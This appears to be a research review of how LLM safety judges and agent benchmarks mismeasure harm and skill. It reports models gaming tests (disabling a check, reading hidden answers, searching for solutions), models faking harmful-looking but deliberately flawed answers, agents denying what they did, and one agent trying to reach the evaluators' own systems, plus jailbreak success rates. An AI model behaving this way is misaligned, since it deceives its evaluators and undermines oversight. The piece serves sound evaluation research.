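A paper using the last judge would have reported that attacks almost never work, even though nearly half of the replies were harmful. Precision doesn't reveal this error, since 16 of the judge's 18 flags were correct. Accuracy isn't much help either, because the judge was right on 57.1% of the replies, and calling all of them safe would have been right on 54.7%.

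Gao acknowledges the study's limits. Gao tested only small judges that are free to run and left closed frontier models for later work. Gao also did not tune the prompts, so their wording may explain some of the misses. All the replies come from one dataset, which Mazeika's team assembled to validate the HarmBench classifier, so the comparison may favor that classifier.

The pattern also appears with a different prompt and different replies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 replies from a Qwen model under attack, to be labelled as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1.0% of the replies as compliance, Gemma 2 9B 1.7% and Qwen3 8B 7.1%. Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, labelled 22.0% as compliance, and the highest figure among the eight judges was 24.8%.

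On a second set of 900 replies, from a Gemma model, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label. It still agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the replies, because most of them were plain refusals. The small judges mostly labeled the harmful replies "evasive", often when the harmful content was presented as a story or a history lesson.

Four people also labelled a sample from each set. Their labels, weighted to represent the full sets, give compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%. The samples were small (equivalent to 59 and 33 replies), so the 95% interval for the first rate is roughly 16% to 38%. That is too wide to show whether Claude Opus 5 undercounts, but it clearly excludes 1%.

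It is less certain why small judges do this. Both studies made them answer with a single word. In Bin Safi's study, the judges that didn't have the problem were either larger or wrote out some reasoning first. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b, which reasons first, reported slightly more compliance than the much larger model in its family. Neither study tested whether a small judge's recall recovers when it reasons before answering, though this would be easy to do.

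### Frontier models as judges

Newer and larger models look much better in most published checks. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with people on whether a reply gave usable harmful content. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested judges on 1,489 rubric items about national security and public safety. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all had kappas between 0.70 and 0.73.

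People don't agree perfectly with each other, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target for a judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two cheaper models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, with three human annotators on 80 examples. The models agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Strong judges can also agree with human readers on some deliberately hard samples. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers chose prompts on which their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had given two similar models different verdicts, expecting these to be borderline cases. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 replies to dangerous requests, and 79% of the time on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request.

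Three things make these results somewhat less reliable. The samples are often tiny. The team checking the judge usually needs it to pass, because the rest of its paper depends on it. Few of the checks use replies from attacks with thousands of tries, where false positives accumulate.

A smaller model can be a better judge than a larger one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 replies, half of which GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and half safe. GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, matched the human labels on 93% of the replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 on only 82%.

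GPT-4o-mini's 93% agreement left 14 errors, and 13 of them were harmful replies that it had called safe. Those 13 came from 100 "safe" verdicts, so the judge can miss much of the harm when most verdicts are "safe", although the paper concludes that its harm rates are only mild underestimates. Suppose the judge flags 5% of a model's replies as harmful. If the sample is typical, 99% of those flags are right and 13% of the other replies are also harmful, so the true rate is about 17%.

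Agreement also varies with the model under test and the subject. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer safety classifiers gave success rates about 30 points apart for those two models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. That study measured the judges' consistency without human labels, so it can show that a judge is unstable but not which of its verdicts are right.

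The most recent frontier judges still disagree widely on hard cases. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models and had five judges from different companies score 6,840 apparent successes. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. Wide disagreement is expected because an earlier judge had flagged all of these replies, as in the coin-flip audit, but the highest rate was still more than three times the lowest on identical text.

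Franco counts a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges confirm it, and reports how the results change under other rules. On the two attacks that all three models faced:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

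Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Which of the other two is less safe depends on the rule: it is Opus 4.8 if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 by a factor of three if the verdict must be unanimous. (Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised its rates.)

Judge bias can distort the comparison if a judge makes errors at different rates on the three models' replies. Franco argues that it cannot, because the same five judges score every model, but nobody has checked whether each judge's error rates are the same across models. Franco read a small sample of the unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 and found them sound, including the roughly one in five where the reply opens like a refusal and then supplies the content. People have not yet labeled a large sample of the contested replies, so it is unknown whether Gemini misses most of the harmful replies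 or the other four judges flag harmless ones.

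## What makes a judge misread a transcript?

A judge repeatedly misreads the same kinds of transcript. Some causes lie in the judge model itself, and others in what the evaluator shows it or asks it to do.

### Tone in place of content

Models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request. A judge can therefore learn to associate apologies with safe replies, and this shortcut fails when a reply apologises and then helps anyway.

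Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models which of two replies was safer. In one test the replies were identical, except that one began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In their example, both replies contained ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The right verdict is a tie, but most judges preferred the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo was the worst, choosing the apologetic copy more often than the original by up to 98 percentage points. Command R Plus called almost every pair a tie, and the smaller Command R favored the original by 49 points.

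In those pairs, the apology was the only difference a judge could use. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared replies from two different models and added the apology to only one model's replies. The apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, still enough to reverse a close comparison. Swapping the order of the two replies changed it by up to 29 points. Wordier phrasing, which many researchers expect judges to reward, changed it by less than 2.5 points. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

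Most safety scores come from judges that label one reply at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, and new human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% as stories, a difference of only 12 replies out of 50. Its false positive rate also fell, from 22% to 14%, so the overall harmful rate it reported would have been 55% for the original replies and 39% for the stories, against a true rate of 50% for both. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful replies as stories than in their original form, and bulleted lists hardly affected any of the judges. Deliberate attacks can do much more damage than a change of style, and in the same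 study they caused some judges to label every harmful reply safe.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced the apology shortcut to training data. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training safety classifiers, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". Dataset builders often take their safe examples from safety-trained models, which refuse, and their harmful examples from models without safety training, which don't. Replies that refuse and then help are missing.

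The team then added a refusal to the start of 282 harmful replies without changing the rest. WildGuard, a classifier trained on that dataset, had labeled 67% of the original replies harmful. Adding the refusal changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, more than half of the replies it had originally caught. Unrelated sentences, such as one naming Paris as the capital of France, changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect, from 5% for "I cannot" to 38% for "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." Refusals in the middle or at the end of a reply also changed verdicts.

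Two classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies were barely more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences. This fits the training-data explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ from WildGuard in other ways.

Tone also causes judges to overrate harm. For *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built about 3,500 pairs of requests and replies, including replies that agree eagerly but supply nothing. Prompted judges overrated these empty replies even when told to treat them as harmless. ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures that compare a reply's wording with a reference answer, were better than the language-model judges at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones. However, they had a harmful reference answer for each request, which evaluators often lack.

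A reply's language, like its tone, affects how a judge scores it. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on advice in regulated fields matched across six languages only 80% of the time, compared with 94% for replies about violence and similar subjects. Google Translate was used to translate the replies and may have changed the meaning of some.

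### The request in place of the reply

A judge normally reads the request and the reply together, and a request for a bomb or a scam contains alarming words even if the reply is harmless. For example, a user might ask for a program that steals passwords, and the model might explain how companies detect such programs. Both texts are about password theft, so a judge that reacts to the subject may flag the reply even though it doesn't help the user steal passwords.

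A malicious request is a poor guide to whether the reply is unsafe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of requests and replies from seven open-weight models. At least 93% of the replies to malicious requests were safe, so a judge that flagged all of those replies would be right at most 7% of the time. Existing classifiers that had learned to label requests, or that used another definition of harm, had at most 50% precision on this collection. It is unclear how much of that shortfall comes from reacting to the request and how much from the different definitions.

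One remedy is to hide the request from the judge. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does this so that the verdict reflects what the model did, not what the prompt was meant to elicit. But a reply may mean little by itself. "Yes, 200 grams should be enough" is harmless in a conversation about flour but may be harmful in one about poison. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) shows the judge the request but tells it to assess only the information that the reply supplies. This seems the better default, though Yang's results on empty replies show that judges don't always follow such instructions.

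### Plausible nonsense

A judge needs some knowledge of chemistry to assess whether a recipe for a poison would work. Without it, the judge can only check whether the text looks like a recipe, with named ingredients, quantities and steps.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with text that seemed harmful but was deliberately flawed and safe. The open-weight model QwQ-32B, for example, explained how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. The researchers removed outright refusals and gave the remaining replies to eight judges. The fakes fooled all of them, including StrongREJECT and another judge built to separate willingness from accuracy. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, but the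 researchers attributed this to its tendency to miss harmful replies of every kind.

The models were told to fake, so the test measures what judges can detect, not how often fakes occur in ordinary safety tests. In a separate experiment, the team gave models an explicit choice between refusing, helping and faking. Many often chose to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The team had again suggested faking and supplied worked examples, so this experiment is also weak evidence of what models do unprompted.

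The rubric determines whether scoring a nonworking recipe as harmful is a judge error. A failed attempt to help still shows willingness, but a deliberate fake doesn't, and neither gives a criminal useful help. People without the relevant expertise also can't tell a fake from a working recipe, so their labels may contain the same mistake and make the judge look accurate.

A model's internal activity can help identify faked replies. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise dishonesty from this activity. On three models of about 32 billion parameters, it flagged over 99% of the faked replies and under 5% of replies to ordinary questions. On maths problems with harmful themes, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong, the probe worked well for most of the larger models and poorly for the smallest. GPT-5 did about as well by reading the models' written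 reasoning, probably because the models often stated there that they meant to deceive. Outside evaluators usually can't see a commercial model's internal activity or full reasoning.

### What the judge never sees

Evaluators sometimes shorten transcripts before judging them. One of the judges in *When Do Model Internals Help?* receives at most the first 600 characters of the request and the first 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) of the reply. If a jailbreak hides its request in a long story, the first 600 characters may contain only the story.

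Truncating ordinary replies may reduce a judge's performance only slightly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, classifiers trained on full replies kept about 85–95% of their performance when given only a third of the text. Truncation is riskier for replies that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content, like some of the jailbreaks Franco read.

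A judge can misread a long transcript even when it receives all of it. Language models often use information near the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. In a run of 300 steps, a judge is therefore more likely to miss a single forbidden command at step 140 than the same command at step 299.

The evaluator may also fail to show the judge the rule that the model broke. Suppose a company tells its support agent never to refund more than $100 without approval, and the agent refunds $400. A judge that receives only the customer's request and the agent's polite confirmation will probably mark the run as a success. A better judge model would not fix this, because the rule is missing from its input.

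Other judges lack background knowledge. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. Explanations did not consistently help on a second set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

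### The agent's own account

A judge can misread a transcript by relying on the summary that an agent usually writes at the end of a run. The summary is short and fluent, and often uses the same words as the rubric, while the tool outputs that could contradict it are long and technical. In a hypothetical run, an agent has to repair a program until its tests pass. The last test output shows two failures. The agent edits one more file, doesn't run the tests again, and writes that all tests now pass. A judge that relies on this summary records a success. In an honesty evaluation, it would miss the kind of unsupported claim that the evaluation was meant to count.

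Judges don't accept every unsupported claim. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a fake authoritative source to replies, no judge clearly favoured the altered replies in the realistic comparison, and some marked them down by up to 8 points. A judge can suspect a citation from its form alone, but to reject a false summary it has to find the one tool output that contradicts it. A program that checks the final state of the environment, such as the reservation database in the flight-booking example, avoids this problem, but only for results recorded there.

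### Text from a related model

A judge may also favour its own replies or those of related models, partly because they make the same mistakes. Training may add to this bias in safety tests, since a judge and a tested model from the same developer have probably learned similar standards for what is acceptable. If both treat a certain kind of medical advice as harmless, for example, the judge will pass it even where the evaluator's rubric forbids it.

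The bias is not universal, as Gemma 4's underrating of Gemma 3 showed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models, including itself, with 12 different judge prompts. Under all 12, Sonnet rated a larger share of its own replies harmful than of GPT-4.1's. The study has no human labels, so Sonnet may still have been too lenient towards its own replies.

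### Answering or refusing instead of grading

A transcript is full of instructions, and language models are trained to follow instructions. If the transcript ends with a user asking for a summary, the judge may write the summary instead of a verdict. If it contains a request for a weapon, the judge may refuse to continue, as it would if a user had asked it directly. The judge prompt in *When Do Model Internals Help?* guards against this by stating that the judge is only classifying existing text and that nobody is asking it to carry out the requests in that text.

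Failed verdicts matter because software such as Inspect leaves them out of the average. Zhang excluded 4.6% of 28,812 verdicts because a program could not read them, and found that the main conclusions held under other ways of handling them. Leaving verdicts out distorts the average more if the judge fails mostly on harmful replies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge refuses to grade 40 of those but labels everything else correctly. The reported rate of harmful replies is then 60 out of 960, or 6.3%, instead of 10%.

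Providers can also interrupt grading by suspending accounts that submit harmful requests for judgment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites frequent suspensions as one reason for excluding proprietary models from its tests.

### Why a vote may not help

Taking the majority verdict of several judges reduces error only if the judges make mistakes on different transcripts. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The majority is still wrong 10% of the time if all three make the same errors.

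Real judges fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation between the judges' errors:

effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate on general questions, averaging 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

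The team also tested judges on 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset. The accuracy advantage of the frontier models mostly disappeared:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 65.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
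| All eleven | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

The vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel was less accurate than the panel's average member. With 300 pairs, a three-point difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that voting helped. Mixing strong and weak models worked better because the two groups made different mistakes.

Shared errors also make agreement look more convincing than it is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

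In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors that a different kind of judge had made. Such strong agreement could also mean that some of the reference labels are wrong and the judges are right.

None of these panels judged jailbreaks. The closest safety evidence, from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, is more encouraging. They built a panel of three judges that were robust or had opposite biases, such as one that favoured the first reply and one that favoured the second. The panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, although apologies and reply order still affected it. They chose its members using results from the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new replies. Even when voting cancels opposite biases, it can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

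### What better models and clearer rubrics repair

Larger models are better judges in some respects. In all three classifier families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller version was more easily misled by an added refusal, by six to seven percentage points on average. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the larger judge in each family agreed better with people but was not consistently more robust to apologies. Even better judges have trouble with fakes, which fooled StrongREJECT when it ran on GPT-5 mini.

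Clearer criteria also help. Yang and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the judge assess separately whether a reply is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. A judge using this prompt beat every other prompted judge on their benchmark, and training a judge with it on only 300 examples improved the results further. The benchmark defines harm by the same three criteria, which gave the new prompt an advantage, but the trained judge also did well on HarmBench's validation replies.

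Small changes in wording can matter more than the rubric's structure. Zhang's 12 prompts all used the same definition of harm, yet the harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The variation was concentrated in copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Models often answer requests for copyrighted text with a paraphrase or a partial quotation, and the shared definition probably didn't settle whether those count as harmful. A more specific rule might remove much of the variation, though Zhang did not test one.

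A judge may also apply its own idea of safety instead of the rubric. Alloula and colleagues found that 13 judges were about equally accurate with and without a written definition. The researchers then changed the definition, for example by making every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Most of them could apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so the problem was not a general failure to follow instructions. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed, but the judges still changed too few. Most of these tests judged requests, but the researchers report a consistent pattern for replies.

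In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies that gave advice in regulated fields as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other five judges were much more lenient. Haiku's verdicts were consistent with a stricter policy than theirs, so the disagreement is weak evidence of which judge reads more carefully.

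Evaluators can also require a judge to quote the passage behind its verdict. A program can then check that the passage exists, and a person can look it up in seconds. If the quotation must come from a tool output, an agent's summary is no longer enough for a pass. Requiring quotations should also reduce verdicts based on tone or on the request, because quoting an apology or an eager opening doesn't show that the response contains a harmful instruction. But a judge can quote the recipe for Neuroxin-9 and still fail to detect that the substance doesn't exist. A related method, splitting the judgement into smaller questions, did best in Mu's comparison with human labels.

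## How can an agent's pass or fail hide what it did?

A program that checks only the end state of a run is unaffected by an agent's apology or confident summary, but it also can't show how the agent reached that state.

### Thousands of steps, one check

In a chat test, the reply is everything the model did, so a judge that reads it has seen all the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may visit websites, edit code and revise its plan over thousands of actions before the grader looks at anything. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful step in a 300-step run is then 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. The run can still pass unless the harmful step changes what the grading program checks.

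Tools add to the problem by letting an agent produce the expected result without doing the intended work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, singles out the ability to run code as a source of unintended solutions. An agent with internet access can also search for the answer to a question that a model limited to writing text would have to answer itself.

### Passes that don't show the skill

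*Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched its own old transcripts for passes of this kind. The paper counts a pass as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how the task was built. This definition doesn't depend on what the model understood or intended, because the measurement is wrong either way.

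People confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported. The last column applies the distinction between judge, task and rubric faults:

| Test | How the agent passed | Cases by model | Share of all runs | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% | Task |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% | Task |
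| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% | Rubric |
| CVE-Bench | Caused the required effect by another route | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o (no counts given) | 4.8% | Rubric and task |

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a secret string. Competitors often post their solutions afterwards, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 found some of these posts. The grader correctly recognised the string, but the task was flawed because the agents had internet access and CAISI had not told them that looking up solutions was against the rules.

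CAISI left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software packages. In two runs, o3 used it to read a later version of the library it was supposed to fix, which already contained the fix. Other evaluators ran the same benchmark offline, which CAISI learned only by reading their transcripts. Two published scores on this benchmark could therefore come from tests with different internet access.

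In one of o4-mini's cases, a check in the code failed when certain data overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini switched off the check, and the unit tests passed. The rubric was at fault because it counted passing the tests as fixing the bug, which o4-mini had not done.

CVE-Bench is meant to test whether an agent can use a known software vulnerability to cause a stated effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. But the instructions did not require the agent to use the vulnerability, and the grader checked only for the effect, so an agent could pass without exploiting it. GPT-4o made one server stop responding by overwhelming it with data instead.

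Most of these percentages are tiny, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds because its search may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, so the rate for one model can be higher. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five passes that suited the tests came from o4-mini, which makes 1% of its runs but 0.2% of the group's. CAISI notes that such loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions, so even a few false passes can matter when two models have similar scores.

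Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess the secret string, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the benchmark restores them before grading. The pass rate doesn't reflect any of this behaviour. That is fine for measuring coding ability, but it is a serious omission if the claim is that the model follows rules.

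Evaluators can close the loopholes they find. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes moving coding tests offline and telling CVE-Bench agents that they must use the stated vulnerability. CAISI also relaxed a rule that forbade agents to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, because a human researcher would normally download the affected program's source code. The old rule put agents that obeyed it at a disadvantage against agents that ignored it. Kirgis and colleagues expect such fixes to remain incomplete because more capable agents will find shortcuts that no designer foresaw.

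Most of CAISI's benchmarks would have given nearly the same scores without the false passes. By June 2026, that was no longer true of every test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

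| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Long tasks have a large influence on the result, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite would take a person eight hours or more. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

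None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody tested. Counting it as a success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to days of software work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The main problem was that the tasks left answers and scoring details where an agent could reach them.

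### Rule-breaking in the UK's cyber tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers tests in which an agent has to find a secret string inside a simulated computer network. The agent is supposed to hack, but each task limits which systems it may attack and how. UK AISI counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not it works.

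Every model tested tried to cheat in some of its runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A model sometimes tried several methods in one run. UK AISI used a language model to search the transcripts and treated the results as lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

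UK AISI published the rates of attempted cheating only as a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4, one of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 would have tried to cheat in about 67.

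More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more. CAISI cites an earlier study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier study used coding tasks deliberately made impossible to solve honestly, and a strong model has little need to cheat on a task it can do.

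Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding, since CAISI found its own rules unclear. The visible reasoning was not reliable either. Models often wrote nothing about the forbidden action, and in some transcripts a model considered whether the action would be cheating and then took it.

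In one of UK AISI's examples, a configuration error had made the task impossible to pass honestly. The agent kept looking for another way in, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A grader that checked only whether the agent had found the string would have recorded an ordinary failure, and the rubric had no category for this behavior.

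UK AISI says that people review the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them. The cheating attempts are therefore mainly evidence about how the models behave, and only indirectly a reason to doubt those results.

### Failures that don't show a lack of skill

τ-Bench Airline, the simulated airline desk in which Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks out of 50, is the best-documented case of errors in the other direction. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, looks up bookings and makes changes, while following a written policy. A program then compares the result with an answer key. The team's list of faults, regrouped here, shows why an agent could do everything right and fail:

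| What was wrong | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't want a certificate "wasted", but nothing defines wasted |
| The database, a tool or the key contains wrong data | 6 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |
| The grader rejects correct actions | 2 | A mismatch between data types makes a correct answer count as wrong |

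Only the last two tasks have a judge fault. The other 23 have task faults, and a perfect grader would not have repaired them.

The nine contradictory answer keys are the most worrying for a safety evaluation, because an agent has to break the policy to pass those tasks. A developer who trained a model to score better on them would be rewarding it for disobeying its instructions.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average all-five pass rate from 20.8% to 40.0%. These tasks made up half of the benchmark, so agents must have averaged only about 1.6% on them. The faulty tasks were almost impossible to pass five times in a row, so even a perfect agent could not have scored far above 50% on the full benchmark.

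A measure that requires success on all five attempts is particularly sensitive to ambiguity. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and an agent picks the expected one half the time, it will pass all five attempts only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The same agent would score about 97% on a measure that requires one success in five.

The doubling does not mean that the agents were twice as good as their scores. The team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often. This is a sensible way to find broken tasks, but some of the tasks it removes may also be difficult, so repairing all 25 rather than removing them could give an average below 40.0%. The search also considered only runs marked as failures, so it could not find undeserved passes, which τ-Bench has also had. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5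 with Claude Code)* (2025), the benchmark once counted empty responses as successes.

Careful reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks and learned only after finishing that a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24. The teams agreed on 20 tasks and together flagged 29. By either count, at least two fifths of the benchmark was broken. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same job, flagged 35 and 33 tasks. They found nearly all of the 25, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that the human reviewers considered sound.

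HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, had a scoring bug that caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, according to Kirgis and colleagues. This was probably the mismatch between stated and required scores described earlier. In January, METR (2026) released a revised task suite that removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions and scoring errors, which lower scores unfairly, and easy shortcuts, which raise them. The net effect on a given model is hard to guess in advance.

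Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% for two reasons. The benchmark's maintainers first replaced their own agent software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which raised the score to 78% with no change in grading. Corrections to nine tasks then raised it to 95%, so about a third of the improvement came from fixing the test.

The grading error came from how the maintainers set the range of accepted answers. They ran each task three times and accepted any answer within the range they would expect from the variation between those runs. For some tasks, all three runs gave exactly the same number, so the range had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Besides this judge fault, there were task faults: some tasks were underspecified, and one depended on a dataset that was no longer online. The maintainers read Opus 4.5's answers on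 the eight affected tasks that could be repaired and marked all eight correct.

Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored about 20%. If no agent can do a task, a grader that rejects correct answers gives the same result as a good one, so the errors appeared only when agents became good enough to produce correct answers. Anthropic similarly warns engineers that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. The risk is that evaluators look closely at a strong model's failures but not its successes. This can only raise the score, because they would miss any cheating that should lower it.

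### Passes that conceal harm

An agent can also complete its task and pass under the judge's rule, yet do something unacceptable along the way. For example, a coding agent might delete a colleague's files to free disk space and then fix the bug correctly. If the unit tests don't use those files, they all pass. The task was sound and the judge applied its rule correctly, but the rubric is at fault if anyone uses the result to claim that the agent is safe to deploy.

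*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how common this is in τ-Bench's airline and retail tasks. Each of three agents attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then checked every transcript for six kinds of violation, including breaking the company's policy, misstating it to the customer, and reporting an action that the agent had not taken. The researchers call a pass with at least one violation a "corrupt success".

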